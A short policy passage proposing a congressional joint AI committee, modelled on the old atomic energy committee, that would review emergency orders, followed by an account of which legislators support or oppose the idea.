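A joint AI committee could have the atomic committee's right to information without its monopoly on legislation. It would receive every emergency order, the evidence behind it and the list of referrals the secretary had declined. Existing committees would still write the laws, and some of their members would sit on the joint committee. Limiting members to six or eight years would reduce the risk that they became advocates for the industry, though the committee would also lose some of the expertise that made the atomic committee useful. After *Chadha*, the committee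 couldn't veto suspensions, but it could hold hearings while an order was still in force.

The idea has some support in the new Democratic majorities but also some powerful opponents. Sen. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint AI committee but lost the December 1 vote for Senate Democratic leader to Sen. Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position on the committee, according to Lau and colleagues. In October Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined to rule out a separate House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against that panel because it could take over part of their committees' work.
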